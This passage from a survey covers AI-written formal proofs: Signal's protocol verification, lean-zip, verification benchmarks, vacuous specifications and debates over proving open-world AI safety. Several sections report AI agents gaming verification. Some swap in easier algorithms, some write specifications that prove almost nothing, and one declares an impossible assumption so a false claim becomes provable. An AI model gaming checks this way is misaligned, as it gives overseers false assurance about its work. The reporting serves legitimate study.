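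Published figures for the length of the proof differ. The summary attached to DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives "over three million lines". The announcement's body, quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026), gives "over six million", consistent with the technical report. The lower number may be left over from an earlier draft.

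Readers of the proofs must trust about 26,000 lines that Lean can't check for them. The news site anoni.net, in *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats* (2026), divides these into 18,000 lines of specifications and definitions and 8,000 lines describing the processor. There are about 250 lines of proof for each trusted line. In 2009, seL4 had about 34 lines of kernel-specific proof for each line of abstract specification, but that specification was only part of what its users had to trust.

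The number of trusted lines matters more than the ratio, which an agent can raise by writing long-winded proofs. At 200 lines an hour, a careful reader would need 130 hours, or more than three working weeks, to read all 26,000. This is feasible for a security team but not for most users. Other proofs can reuse the 8,000 lines about the processor, as with the RISC-V model.

The agents also audited the finished work and flagged about 1% of it for people to examine. This saves a lot of time, but if the agents overlook a misleading definition, the reviewers may overlook it too. Anyone can download the proofs and run Lean on them, but that would not reveal a misleading definition either.

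Twenty person-weeks is far less than the 11 person-years that the seL4 group spent on its kernel-specific proof. However, *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* notes that the project built partly on earlier verification of Signal done without AI. Google has described the method as computationally demanding but has not disclosed what the computing cost. Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the method's developers, said there was "a long distance to go" before it could cover all the world's software.

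### Symbolic and computational proofs

Cryptographers use two kinds of model to define what an attacker can do, and the project includes proofs in both.

A symbolic model treats messages as expressions and gives the attacker a fixed list of rules for combining them. One rule might be that an attacker who has both an encrypted message and its key can obtain the message:

$$\text{enc}(k, m),\; k \;\;\vdash\;\; m$$

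In a symbolic model, a message is secret if no sequence of permitted steps lets the attacker produce it. The attacker may intercept, replay and recombine messages in any way, so the model is good at exposing mistakes in a protocol's logic. But it assumes perfect cryptography, so an attacker without the key $k$ learns nothing about the message $m$. A real cipher with a flaw might reveal the first few letters of $m$, and the symbolic model cannot represent such a leak.

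A computational model works with actual strings of bits. The attacker can be any program that runs in a realistic amount of time, and it is allowed a tiny chance of success. The proof is a reduction, which shows how to turn any successful attack on the protocol into an attack on one of its cryptographic functions. A typical result has this form:

$$\Pr[\text{attack on the protocol succeeds}] \;\le\; q \cdot \epsilon$$

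where $\epsilon$ is the greatest chance of breaking the function in one use and $q$ is the number of uses. If $\epsilon$ is $2^{-100}$ and the phones use the function a billion times, or about $2^{30}$, the attacker's chance is at most $2^{-70}$.

Nobody has proved that $\epsilon$ is small for the functions that Signal uses. Cryptographers believe it because attacks on these functions have failed for decades, though the newer post-quantum methods have been tested for a much shorter time. If somebody found a fast way to undo Diffie–Hellman, the theorem would still be valid, but the bound would be useless.

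A large quantum computer could do that. The symbolic proofs show that the handshake's secrecy holds against a future attacker with a quantum computer, but the computational proofs cover only attackers with conventional computers. The result is weakest for SPQR, the part of the Triple Ratchet that adds post-quantum secrets during a conversation. Signal added SPQR so that a chat could recover from a theft even when the thief has a quantum computer. The proof does not establish this recovery, only that adding SPQR leaves the protocol no weaker than the older Double Ratchet.

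### Two old bugs and fifteen gaps

The proofs revealed no new vulnerabilities in the parts of libsignal that they cover. This could mean that the code is good, or that the specifications are too weak to detect its faults. To test the second possibility, the researchers reintroduced two bugs, which Signal had fixed long ago, into an isolated copy of the code. One caused the program to save an unsafe session state. The other broke the check on a public key when two parties reconnected.

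EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that for each bug, the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the program violated one of the symbolic security theorems. A mere failure to prove the faulty versions secure would have been ambiguous, because agents also get stuck on true statements.

This is a good test for a vacuous specification, since the buggy programs would have satisfied one. Other projects could easily copy it. But two bugs are a small sample, and the researchers already knew about both. Because the test concerned the symbolic theorems, it is weaker evidence about the computational ones.

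Antipov reports that the team found 15 gaps and errors in an earlier academic analysis of the Double Ratchet, none of them faults in Signal's code. They show that experts can miss steps in a published security argument, much as programmers miss cases in code.

### What the theorems leave out

The verified program is libsignal-cli, a small command-line test harness rather than the Signal app. It sets up one-to-one sessions and exchanges messages. The researchers linked it with version 0.105.4 of libsignal and compiled it for AArch64 Linux with the standard Rust compiler. Most phones have AArch64 processors, so this binary is closer to what people use than a RISC-V one would be. The theorems don't cover the Android and iPhone apps. Chaudhuri and colleagues expect the results to carry over if the apps run the protocol code unchanged, but they haven't proved this.

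Several other exclusions could matter in practice:

- **Key generation.** Every promise depends on keys that an attacker can't guess. In 2006 a faulty change to the OpenSSL library in Debian, a version of Linux, left only about 32,768 possible keys of each type and size, and it went unnoticed for almost two years. The theorems about Signal's messages would remain true with a generator as bad as that, because they assume good keys.
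- **Cryptographic functions.** The proofs use specifications of how functions such as encryption should behave. They don't show that the code for those functions meets the specifications.
- **First contact.** The theorems assume that both people already have each other's correct identity keys. If an attacker supplied a false key at the start, Alice could have a perfectly encrypted conversation with the attacker. Signal added automatic key verification in August 2026, but the proofs don't cover it.
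- **Several devices.** The machine-code theorems apply only if each person uses a single device. Antipov mentions an attack in which somebody links an extra device to a victim's chats, which requires no broken cryptography.
- **Side channels and leftover secrets.** As with seL4, an attacker might infer a key from timing or power use. The theorems also exclude other secrets in memory, so a forgotten copy of an old key could undermine forward secrecy.

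The proofs also don't cover group chats or sealed sender, the feature that hides who sent a message. WhatsApp has its own software, and Antipov cites a 2026 study that found differences between libsignal and WhatsApp Web's implementation.

### SymCrypt and the compiler

Microsoft has verified some of the cryptographic functions that the Signal proofs assume are correct, but in its own library, SymCrypt, which Windows and Azure use. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes the proofs. The first release covers the Rust code for SHA-3, a standard hash function, and ML-KEM, a standard key-agreement method designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Test versions of Windows already run this code.

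One step of ML-KEM transforms a list of 256 numbers, each below 3,329, so that later multiplications are faster. If $D$ converts the program's array into the mathematical object it represents, the theorem has roughly this form:

$$\forall a \text{ well-formed}:\quad D(\text{ntt}_{\text{Rust}}(a)) = \text{ntt}_{\text{standard}}(D(a))$$

It covers about $10^{902}$ possible lists. The specification follows the published standard loop by loop, so a reviewer can compare them side by side. Microsoft's engineers also run the specification on the official test examples to catch copying errors. Signal's developers have no standard test for "the attacker learns nothing", which makes their specification harder to check.

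Microsoft's proofs still depend on the Rust compiler being correct. A tool called Aeneas translates an intermediate form of the Rust code into Lean, and the proofs apply to that translation. The compiler turns the intermediate form into machine code without a proof, so a compiler bug could make the Windows version wrong. The proofs also depend on the correctness of Aeneas and of hand-reviewed models of some special processor instructions. AlphaProof Code avoids relying on the compiler by proving properties of the compiler's output.

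A separate public project, Signal Shot, aims to verify the Signal protocol and its Rust code using Aeneas (Lean FRO, 2026). Signal runs it with the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, and the Beneficial AI Foundation, where Max Tegmark represents the project.

Proofs about source code are easier to keep up to date. When SymCrypt's code changes, Microsoft's tools regenerate the Lean model and rerun the proofs, and AI agents help repair those that fail. Signal's engineers already work this way on a small scale. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes proofs about the core of SPQR that run automatically, so the engineers find out if a change might make the program fail. DeepMind's theorems are stronger, but the next version of libsignal will need new proofs.

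## AI agents that write both the code and its proof

In the Signal and open-source library projects, AI wrote proofs about programs written by people. An AI that writes the program too can choose a design that is easy to prove correct. But if it also writes the specification, the proof may show only that the program does what the AI decided it should do. With enough attempts, the best models can now often produce code and a valid proof, though for realistic software the specification is turning out to be the harder part.

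### lean-zip

de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes an experiment by Kim Morrison, an engineer at the Lean FRO. With little human guidance, Claude rewrote zlib, a widely used C library for compressing data, in Lean. The new version, lean-zip, passed zlib's existing tests. Claude then proved a round-trip theorem, which says that decompressing a compressed file returns the original:

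$$\forall d, \ell:\quad |d| < 2^{30}\ \text{bytes} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{decompress}(\text{compress}(d, \ell)) = d$$

Here $d$ is the data and $\ell$ is the compression level, which trades speed against file size. Claude's proof used a counter, known as fuel, that caps the number of steps a function may take. Claude set the limit of $2^{30}$ bytes, or 1 GiB, so that the fuel could not run out. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the limit, but it was still in the theorem when he presented the result in May (de Moura, 2026, in *Lean*).

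The theorem is useful but weaker than it looks. Two programs that copy their input would satisfy it without compressing anything. The theorem also doesn't show that lean-zip can read files made by other programs, since a compressor and decompressor could both use the same wrong format. The evidence for compatibility comes from the test suite.

In April a blogger used a Claude agent with standard bug-finding tools to search lean-zip for faults, and described the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not give up on code it knew to be verified. After about 105 million fuzzing runs, the agent had found two faults, both outside what the theorem covered.

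The more serious fault was in Lean's runtime, the unproved C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store $n$ bytes, the runtime reserves $n + 24$ bytes of memory. If a ZIP file lists the size of its contents as $2^{64} - 1$ bytes, the sum wraps around to 23, and the program then tries to read the contents into a 23-byte space. A malicious 156-byte file could trigger this, and the bug was in every version of Lean released up to then. The other fault was in lean-zip's archive reader, which Claude had proved nothing about. If a file listed the size of its contents as several exabytes, the reader tried to allocate that much memory and crashed. The ordinary unzip program avoids this by first comparing the listed size with the size of the file.

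The agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. This is due more to Lean than to the round-trip theorem. Lean's language rules already prevent most memory errors, and the unproved archive reader had none either. zlib's *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library* lists several such errors in the C version, including a function that could write up to 8 MB past the end of a 32 KB buffer.

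### Competition problems

A single success like lean-zip doesn't show how often AI can do this. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, tested ten models on 1,006 problems from programming competitions. The models had to write programs in Rust and prove them correct with the verification tool Verus. Each problem comes with a specification, code and proof that experts have checked, so the researchers could test each skill separately as well as all three together. These are the best four models' success rates with one attempt per problem:

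| Model | Code | Specification | Proof, given correct code and specification | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.5% | 57.2% | 13.8% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 22.6% | 12.9% | 3.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.4% | 27.2% | 12.5% | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.8% | 17.3% | 13.5% | 3.5% |

The other six models (GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, GLM-4.7-Flash, Qwen 3.6 and the Pro and Flash versions of DeepSeek V4) all scored below 1.5% on the full task.

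GPT-5.5's 6.8% is close to the 7.7% expected if its three success rates were independent ($0.975 \times 0.572 \times 0.138 \approx 0.077$). The low proof rate reduces this figure the most, and it depends heavily on allowing only one attempt. On a sample of 200 problems, GPT-5.5 proved 48.5% when it could read the verifier's error messages and revise its proof up to ten times. At that rate, the same multiplication would give about 27%.

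Agents that can search a library and keep trying have scored higher still, though on different problems. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) gave GPT-5.4 423 specifications written in Lean and allowed up to 50 model calls for each. It produced verified code for 95.0% of the specifications.

### Whole repositories

Real software consists of many functions that depend on each other. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) therefore builds a benchmark from 43 software repositories, translated into Lean, with 2,705 specifications in total. An agent has 90 minutes to write a repository's missing functions and prove that they meet every specification. It can't edit the specifications.

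GPT-5.5, at a high reasoning setting, completed 27 of the 43 repositories. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8, while Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 at its default setting completed 2 each. GPT-5.5 at the high setting proved 87.3% of the individual specifications, so it partly proved most of the repositories it failed to complete. The unproved specifications often depended on the same few missing invariants. The two Claude models were often still writing proofs when time ran out, so a longer limit might have raised their scores.

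In five cases an agent made the proofs easier by replacing a complicated algorithm with a simpler one. These agents proved all 250 specifications involved, but only 201 when they had to use the original code. The simpler programs were correct but less efficient, which the specifications allowed.

None of these tests included newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4, which helped to write the specifications for Signal, so today's best models would probably score higher. The Signal and open-source proofs are better evidence of what current AI can prove, although the code in those projects already existed.

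### Real software issues

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), the most realistic benchmark, adds a formal specification and a verified solution to each of 500 bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. In one report, a plotting library cut off the top of a histogram. The specification requires the plot's bounding box to contain every point and to touch the outermost point on each side, which rules out boxes that are too large.

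Ma and colleagues tested only Claude Opus 4.8. Working without specifications, it passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of the issues. AI auditors then looked for inputs on which each passing solution behaved differently from the correct one. They rejected 134 of the 425 passing solutions, which lowered the success rate to 58.2%.

| What Claude had | Issues resolved, by hidden tests |
|---|---|
| The issue only | 85.0% |
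| The issue and a verifier, with its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The issue and the location of the fix | 88.2% |
| The issue, a verifier and a correct specification | 94.0–96.2% |

The ranges cover three different verifiers. Claude got no clear benefit from writing its own specification, but being supplied with a correct one helped a lot. The comparison somewhat favours the supplied specifications, because the AI that wrote them had seen the correct fix and the hidden tests, so it could settle questions that the bug report left open.

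When Ma and colleagues asked Claude to write specifications alone, auditors accepted only 56%. The rejected specifications usually described some of the functions involved correctly but omitted others, so a program could satisfy them and still not fix the bug.

The guarantee is incomplete even if the specification is correct. The verifier checks a version of the fix written in its own language, and AI judges decide whether the Python version makes the same change. The researchers also tested but did not prove the proof's assumptions about the functions that the fix calls.

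### Proofs after refactoring

Programmers often refactor code, which means reorganising it without changing what it does. In *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, Mandiga and Li (2026) tested whether existing proofs still work afterwards. They made 458 altered versions of small Lean programs, used Lean to confirm that each always gives the same result as the original, and reran the old proofs unchanged.

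The theorem is still true after such a change, but the proof may fail because it refers to details of the old code. For example, many proofs begin by replacing a function's name with its definition. If a programmer moves that definition into a new helper function, this step produces only a call to the helper, and the proof fails.

After structural changes like this, only 4.3% of the human-written proofs still worked, compared with 13% to 27% of proofs by three specialised AI provers (DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and two sizes of Goedel-Prover-V2). When Mandiga and Li could try repairing a broken proof by changing a single name, this fixed 51 of 54 human proofs and 58 of 85 AI proofs. The programs were short and the provers much smaller than frontier models, so the percentages may not apply to larger projects. But they suggest that a broken proof can be easy to repair, which matters for libraries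 that change with every release.

### Verified but vacuous

Some reported success rates count programs about which AI has proved almost nothing. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, distinguish three ways in which AI-written verified code can fail. Suppose the task is to return the largest number $r$ in a list $a$. A full specification is

$$r \in a \;\wedge\; \forall i:\ a_i \le r$$

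- The verifier may reject the proof.
- The verifier may accept a program whose proof never uses this specification. The AI might put the formula in a separate file and then not require the program to satisfy it.
- The program may satisfy a specification that is too weak, such as $r \ge 0$. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 then passes.

Vempaty and colleagues measured the second kind of failure by using Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition (a statement about the program's result) that referred to a definition in the separate specification file.

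Besides the 1.9%, 3.4% of the programs had postconditions that did not refer to that file, and some of those may be perfectly good. The remaining 94.7% had no postcondition, largely because the example in the original system's prompt had none. Dafny's acceptance of these programs shows that they terminate, among other things, but not that their answers are right. Most of the answers probably were right, since 92.6% of all the programs passed the basic tests.

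Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires every verified component to have at least one postcondition that refers to a definition in the specification file. This rules out the second failure but not the third. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of its fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are an obvious possible cause, but errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust could also be responsible. On the second set, 1,316 programs passed both verification and the hidden tests, but only 535 of them had specifications that passed separate checks.

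A theorem can also be vacuous because its assumptions can never all be true. In an example from Tolmach and Klaus, a model had to translate a false algebraic claim into Lean: if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$. The correct value is 45. The model declared $x$ to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

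Measuring how well AI writes specifications is difficult, because a proof may fail only because the prover is too weak. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, all from 2025 or earlier, on HumanEval. A specification passed if an AI prover could show that it accepts known correct answers and could not show that it accepts wrong ones. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 28.05%, ahead of GPT-5 at 15.24% and Claude 4.5 Opus at 14.63%. But with the same prover, specifications written by human experts passed the correct-answer part only 30.49% of the time, so the scores largely reflect the prover's limits.

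In that study, every specification that accepted all the correct answers also passed the test of rejecting wrong ones. A specification for a short, self-contained function has few requirements to omit. SWE-Proof's bug reports often involve several functions, and the main problem with their specifications was missing requirements.

### Keles's argument

Keles argues that formal verification is not itself verifiable. A checker can test a proof without human review, but somebody has to examine the definitions, the models and the checker. A bug report is easy to confirm because it only has to show that one bad input exists, and anyone can run the program on that input and see it fail. A proof has to cover all inputs, and a single mistake in a definition can make the result meaningless.

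This was less of a problem when proofs took more work. The researchers behind seL4 and CompCert staked their reputations on their specifications, reviewers examined them, and other people built verified systems on top. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold, far more than people can review this carefully. Keles wants developers to drop the phrase and state which properties they proved and what they assumed.

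Tolmach and Klaus describe a case in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of etcd, a database that uses a well-known protocol called Raft. Claude returned essentially the description of Raft from the original paper. This model passed every automatic check but had little to do with etcd's code.

One response is to reduce how much people must review. Proofs about machine code remove the compiler and the programming language from the trusted base, though Keles points out that the models of the processor and of Linux remain. Where a proof does need a model of the source code, Tolmach and Klaus prefer a fixed translation program to an AI, because correcting one of its rules corrects every program it translates. To shrink specifications, de Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification and having AI prove that a fast program always gives the same result.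 For instance, a few lines that check every item in turn would be enough to specify a fast search of a sorted list. This works only for tasks that have such a simple solution, which excludes many features that users see. Keles compares these features to a car seat, for which no formula defines correctness.

Human approval is another safeguard, and AlphaProof Code's gatekeeper enforces it by accepting only proofs of the approved statement. But experts can miss flaws, and tests of VeriContest's specifications found 60 that were incomplete even after expert review. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 twice if the number is missing, but its specification accepted the answer −9 and −8.

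Xie and colleagues found these errors by turning each postcondition into a program and running it on wrong answers, many of which they produced by inserting small errors into correct code. A postcondition that accepts a wrong answer is too weak. They could convert 85% of the postconditions this way, and experts checked the rest by hand. SWE-Proof adds a simple test for any bug fix, requiring that the old, faulty code fail to meet the new specification. These tests can miss errors, but they produce the kind of evidence Keles trusts, a specific case that anyone can check.

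A specification can also demand too much. Suppose one requires a compressor to make every file shorter and still recover the original. There are $2^n$ files of $n$ bits but only $2^n - 1$ shorter ones, so two files would have to share a compressed version, and no program could recover both. An agent that has to meet such a specification can only fail or cheat. Vero gives it a third option, which is to prove that no program $P$ satisfies the specification $S$:

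$$\neg\, \exists P:\ S(P)$$

Agents can also prove that several specifications contradict each other, even if each can be satisfied alone. While building the benchmark, Ye and colleagues used this method to find several errors that human reviewers had missed. The method can't detect a specification that is too weak, because a weak specification is easy to satisfy.

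## What the cases share, and their distance from open-world guarantees

Claude has proved claims like "this parser never crashes" for test programs built from 123 libraries. A parser is a program that reads data in some format, as cJSON does. Nobody knows how to prove "this AI never helps cause a pandemic", which would need an open-world guarantee because it covers what people and viruses do after the AI has answered. The systems that people and AI have verified so far are much more like the parser, even when they control trains or aircraft.

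### The cases side by side

| Case | Property proved | Environment model | Left trusted | Failures seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | C code meets its specification, plus security properties on some processors | Processor instructions, without timing | Hardware, boot code, cache management | Cache and register bugs in unproved code; timing attacks |
| CompCert compiler | Compiled program behaves as its C source allows | Definitions of C and of each processor | Parts of the front end, final printing stage, assembler | Wrong code from unproved parts; errors in processor models |
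| Métro Line 14 | Train-control software meets its B specification | Assumptions about trains and track | Atelier B, translation to Ada, track data | None reported in the original software |
| Airbus A340 flight control | No run-time errors in the C code | A range for each input | Astrée, compiler, sensors | None reported |
| ACAS X | Advice is safe from certain positions | Obedient pilot, straight-flying intruder, exact measurements | Sensors, pilots, interpolation between table entries | Billions of table entries with advice that was not provably safe |
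| RSS for cars | Car never hits the one in front | Limits on braking and response time | Perception, choice of limits | None reported, but no complete car has a proof |
| ACAS Xu networks | Limits on single pieces of advice | Ranges for five inputs | The verifier's arithmetic | Collisions in simulation |
| 123 open-source libraries | Test programs exit normally on inputs under 64 MB | RISC-V, Linux, fixed memory | Those models, hardware | Known flaws in cJSON outside the theorem |
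| Signal | One-to-one messages stay secret and authentic | Arm processor, attackers who control the network | Cryptographic functions, key generation | None reported, but the proofs date from November 2026 |
| lean-zip | Decompressing returns the original | Rules of the Lean language | Lean's runtime | Memory error in the runtime; crash in the unproved archive reader |

These failures came from unproved code, mistakes in a model, or situations the theorem didn't cover, so none of them contradicts a theorem.

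The successful cases share four conditions. One is a specification short enough for people to review and unlikely to change often. Given a model of the processor, the no-crash theorem can be stated in one line, and what counted as a memory error in 2003 still does. Signal's specifications are much longer, probably near the limit of what a security team will read carefully.

Engineers also know the system's surroundings, usually because they built them. A processor's manual describes every instruction, and the Métro's operator controls the track and the trains. Where other people were involved, researchers modeled them with a few numbers, such as how hard a driver can brake.

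The interface between the system and its surroundings is narrow. A parser receives a string of bytes. The ACAS Xu networks take five numbers and choose among five pieces of advice.

Finally, developers usually designed the system with proof in mind, or restricted it until a proof became possible. seL4's developers avoided function pointers and kept interrupts off most of the time. AI has relaxed this condition more than the others, since nobody wrote libsignal or most of the 123 libraries with these proofs in mind. But the theorems were restricted instead, to one device per person for libsignal and to single-threaded test programs for the libraries.

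The pandemic claim meets none of these conditions. People disagree about what counts as helping, the environment includes every laboratory in the world, and the interface is ordinary language. Developers also train large language models to be capable, with little regard for whether anyone can prove properties of them.

### An audit of three verified distributed systems

People found many of the failures in the table through ordinary use or by chance, so they may be a biased sample. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) searched more systematically in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spending more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. Distributed systems like these keep copies of the same data on several servers, and the copies must stay consistent even if a server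 crashes or the network loses a message. The protocols for this are notoriously hard to implement correctly.

Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Unproved code connecting the verified program to the network and disk | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

In Verdi, for example, each server regularly saved a snapshot of its data but erased the old snapshot before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. In another case, a server tried to update a copy that was more than 500,000 requests behind, ran out of memory for nested function calls, and crashed. Fonseca and colleagues count this among the 11, but the function that crashed came from verified code, and the proof didn't cover its memory use.

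The bugs in the tools were more alarming. IronFleet's package contained incompatible files that made its automatic prover crash. A build script read only the first line of output, which reported no errors, and missed the later line that reported the crash. The script therefore accepted any program, including one that asserted "false".

One of the specification bugs is disputed. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet so that it no longer detected duplicate requests, and the altered program still passed verification. A bank using such a server might process the same payment twice. IronFleet's developers replied that preventing this had never been part of their specification.

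Fonseca and colleagues attribute the lack of bugs found in the verified protocols to redundancy. A verified component can violate its specified property only if a programmer makes a mistake and the specification or the verifier has a matching fault that hides it. For comparison, they examined a year of bug reports from four unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are larger and have many more users. Three prototypes are also a small sample, but the pattern matches experience with seL4, CompCert and HACL*.

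Most of the bugs were in a few hundred lines at the boundary between proved and unproved code. The researchers built a tool to test this boundary, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. A parser's boundary is small enough to test this way. For the AI in the pandemic claim, the boundary includes everything its users might do with its answers, so most of the problem would lie at the boundary, where bugs tend to occur.

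### Four gaps between the parser and the pandemic

Proving the pandemic claim would first require defining the harm. It is clear whether a parser has exited normally, but the same explanation of how viruses spread could help a terrorist, a nurse or a vaccine developer. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a rule against harming people needs formal definitions of both harm and causation, for which only theoretical proposals exist. A simpler rule, such as a ban on naming certain pathogens, would be easy to check, but they warn that a substitute that tracks harm well in normal situations may stop doing so when a capable system optimises for it.

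RSS comes closest to closing this gap, because it defines what it means for a car to cause an accident using only quantities such as speed, distance and response time. But its definition leaves out serious harms, such as a robotaxi dragging a pedestrian after a collision someone else caused. Responsibility for helping to cause a pandemic is much harder to define, because many people could be involved over several years.

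The pandemic claim also needs a model of people and of biology. For people, the nearest case is the later work on ACAS X, which assumes the other pilot may make any manoeuvre within certain limits instead of predicting one. This works because an aircraft's acceleration is limited. Nothing similar limits what a reader might do with an explanation of virology. If the model lets readers do anything physically possible, almost any useful answer might contribute to a pandemic, so the only AI that provably meets the specification is one that never answers. For biology, none of the environment models in the table describes a disease or a living cell.

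Large learned systems are also hard to verify. The closest case is the ACAS Xu networks, for which researchers proved statements about whole ranges of inputs, but those networks are tiny compared with a language model. Developers can avoid verifying a network by checking what it does instead, as ModelPlex does for a car's controller. The car's check is a few inequalities, but a check on an answer about virology would have to determine whether the answer helps cause a pandemic, which again requires a definition of harm and a model of people.

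The last gap is keeping the assumptions true after deployment. A compiled parser doesn't change until somebody recompiles it. Among physical systems, the original Line 14 comes closest to this stability, because its operator controlled the track and trains for 25 years and could decide when to change them. Nobody controls the assumptions behind the pandemic claim. An answer that is harmless while few people can make DNA may become dangerous once cheap synthesis machines are common. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving a guarantee an expiry date, after which the system shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. This limits how outdated the assumptions can become, but somebody still has to notice which ones have changed.

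### Dickson's objections and the replies

In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that formal verification would not provide strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near future. Steve Omohundro replied at length, defending the plan he had published with Max Tegmark. Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated several of Dickson's objections in their earlier framework.

Dickson first objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used a verification tool called PropCheck on the software of the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of it.

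Omohundro answered that physicists already have a complete theory of what happens under everyday conditions, and that engineers can design machines to be easy to verify. Proofs don't require simulating every movement either. Omohundro's example is a weight on a spring. If there is no friction, its total energy $E$ never changes, which limits how far it can move:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad |x| \le \sqrt{\frac{2E}{k}}$$

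Here $m$ is the mass, $v$ the speed, $k$ the spring's stiffness and $x$ the distance from the resting position. If the energy is 0.5 joules and the stiffness is 100 newtons per metre, the weight never moves more than 10 centimetres from that position, however long it swings.

This is a good reply for machines. The proof that a braking car stops before a wall works the same way, so Dickson is too pessimistic in expecting guarantees only about rough approximations over short periods. But people and viruses have no known conserved quantity that limits the harm they can do, and nobody designed them to be easy to verify. Knowing the laws of physics doesn't help much if no computer can work out what they imply for a human body.

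Omohundro also proposed writing engineers' rules for safe bridges in Lean and proving that each new design follows them. Another participant objected that such rules work because the designer wants the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to collapse could probably find a design that follows every rule and still fails. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would probably not withstand powerful adversaries. The objection applies to any specification an untrusted AI has to meet, and formalising the existing rules doesn't answer it.

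#### DNA synthesis

Dickson's second objection is that the worst threats are too complex to model. To prove that a new virus is harmless, researchers would have to simulate its effects on a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Measuring the body's starting state would be just as difficult. Researchers at Google mapped one millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so a whole brain would need 1.4 million.

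Omohundro replied that the plan doesn't require anyone to predict which sequences are harmful. A DNA synthesis machine could instead refuse any sequence that lacks a digital signature from a responsible authority:

$$\forall x:\quad \text{machine makes } x \;\Rightarrow\; \text{authority signed } x$$

This property is much closer to the parser claim than to the pandemic claim, and engineers could plausibly prove it for a suitable machine. It would be useful, since Omohundro says anyone can buy a synthesis machine without such controls for a few thousand dollars. But the theorem would still be true if the authority signed a dangerous sequence by mistake, because it guarantees only that the machine follows the authority's decisions.

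Dickson's objection is much stronger against an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, in which an AI verifies that the risk from each sequence stays below a conservative bound. This verification needs a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that physics alone can't show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. They propose inferring those facts from data, with a cautious allowance for uncertainty. But a model cautious enough to reject everything unfamiliar would also reject new vaccines.

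Another participant made a similar point about ordinary software. A programmer might prove that a program resists attack, but proving that it never harms anything else would require a model of every system it might contact. For example, a series of innocent-looking requests might trigger an unknown bug in somebody's old database server.

#### Probability bounds and fallbacks

A defender of guaranteed safe AI pointed out that the framework accepts a limit on the probability of harm instead of demanding certainty. Dickson replied that a machine with even a 1% chance of making a pathogen is of little use, and that a model good enough to give 50% confidence would need almost as much detail as one that gave near-certainty.

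The required probability doesn't have to be zero, since society accepts small risks from aircraft. The difficulty is that the model itself may be wrong. Suppose a proof limits the probability of harm to $\delta$ when the model is accurate, and the model is inaccurate with probability $\epsilon$. Then

$$\Pr[\text{harm}] \;\le\; \delta + \epsilon$$

If $\delta$ is one in a billion but $\epsilon$ is 1%, the overall guarantee bounds the total risk at only about 1%. Engineers can reduce $\epsilon$ for a processor by running millions of test programs, but nobody can run repeated trials of pandemics.

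Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans against humanity, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This doesn't follow, because a safety proof has to cover every plan, while an attacker's model only has to be accurate about one that works. Their better argument is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit.

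They also propose runtime monitoring with a trusted backup, much as ModelPlex provides for cars. A car can often brake in time, but no backup can withdraw instructions for making a pathogen once an AI has published them. The monitor would have to recognise the danger and stop the answer before anyone saw it.

#### Help from AI, and which machine the proof describes

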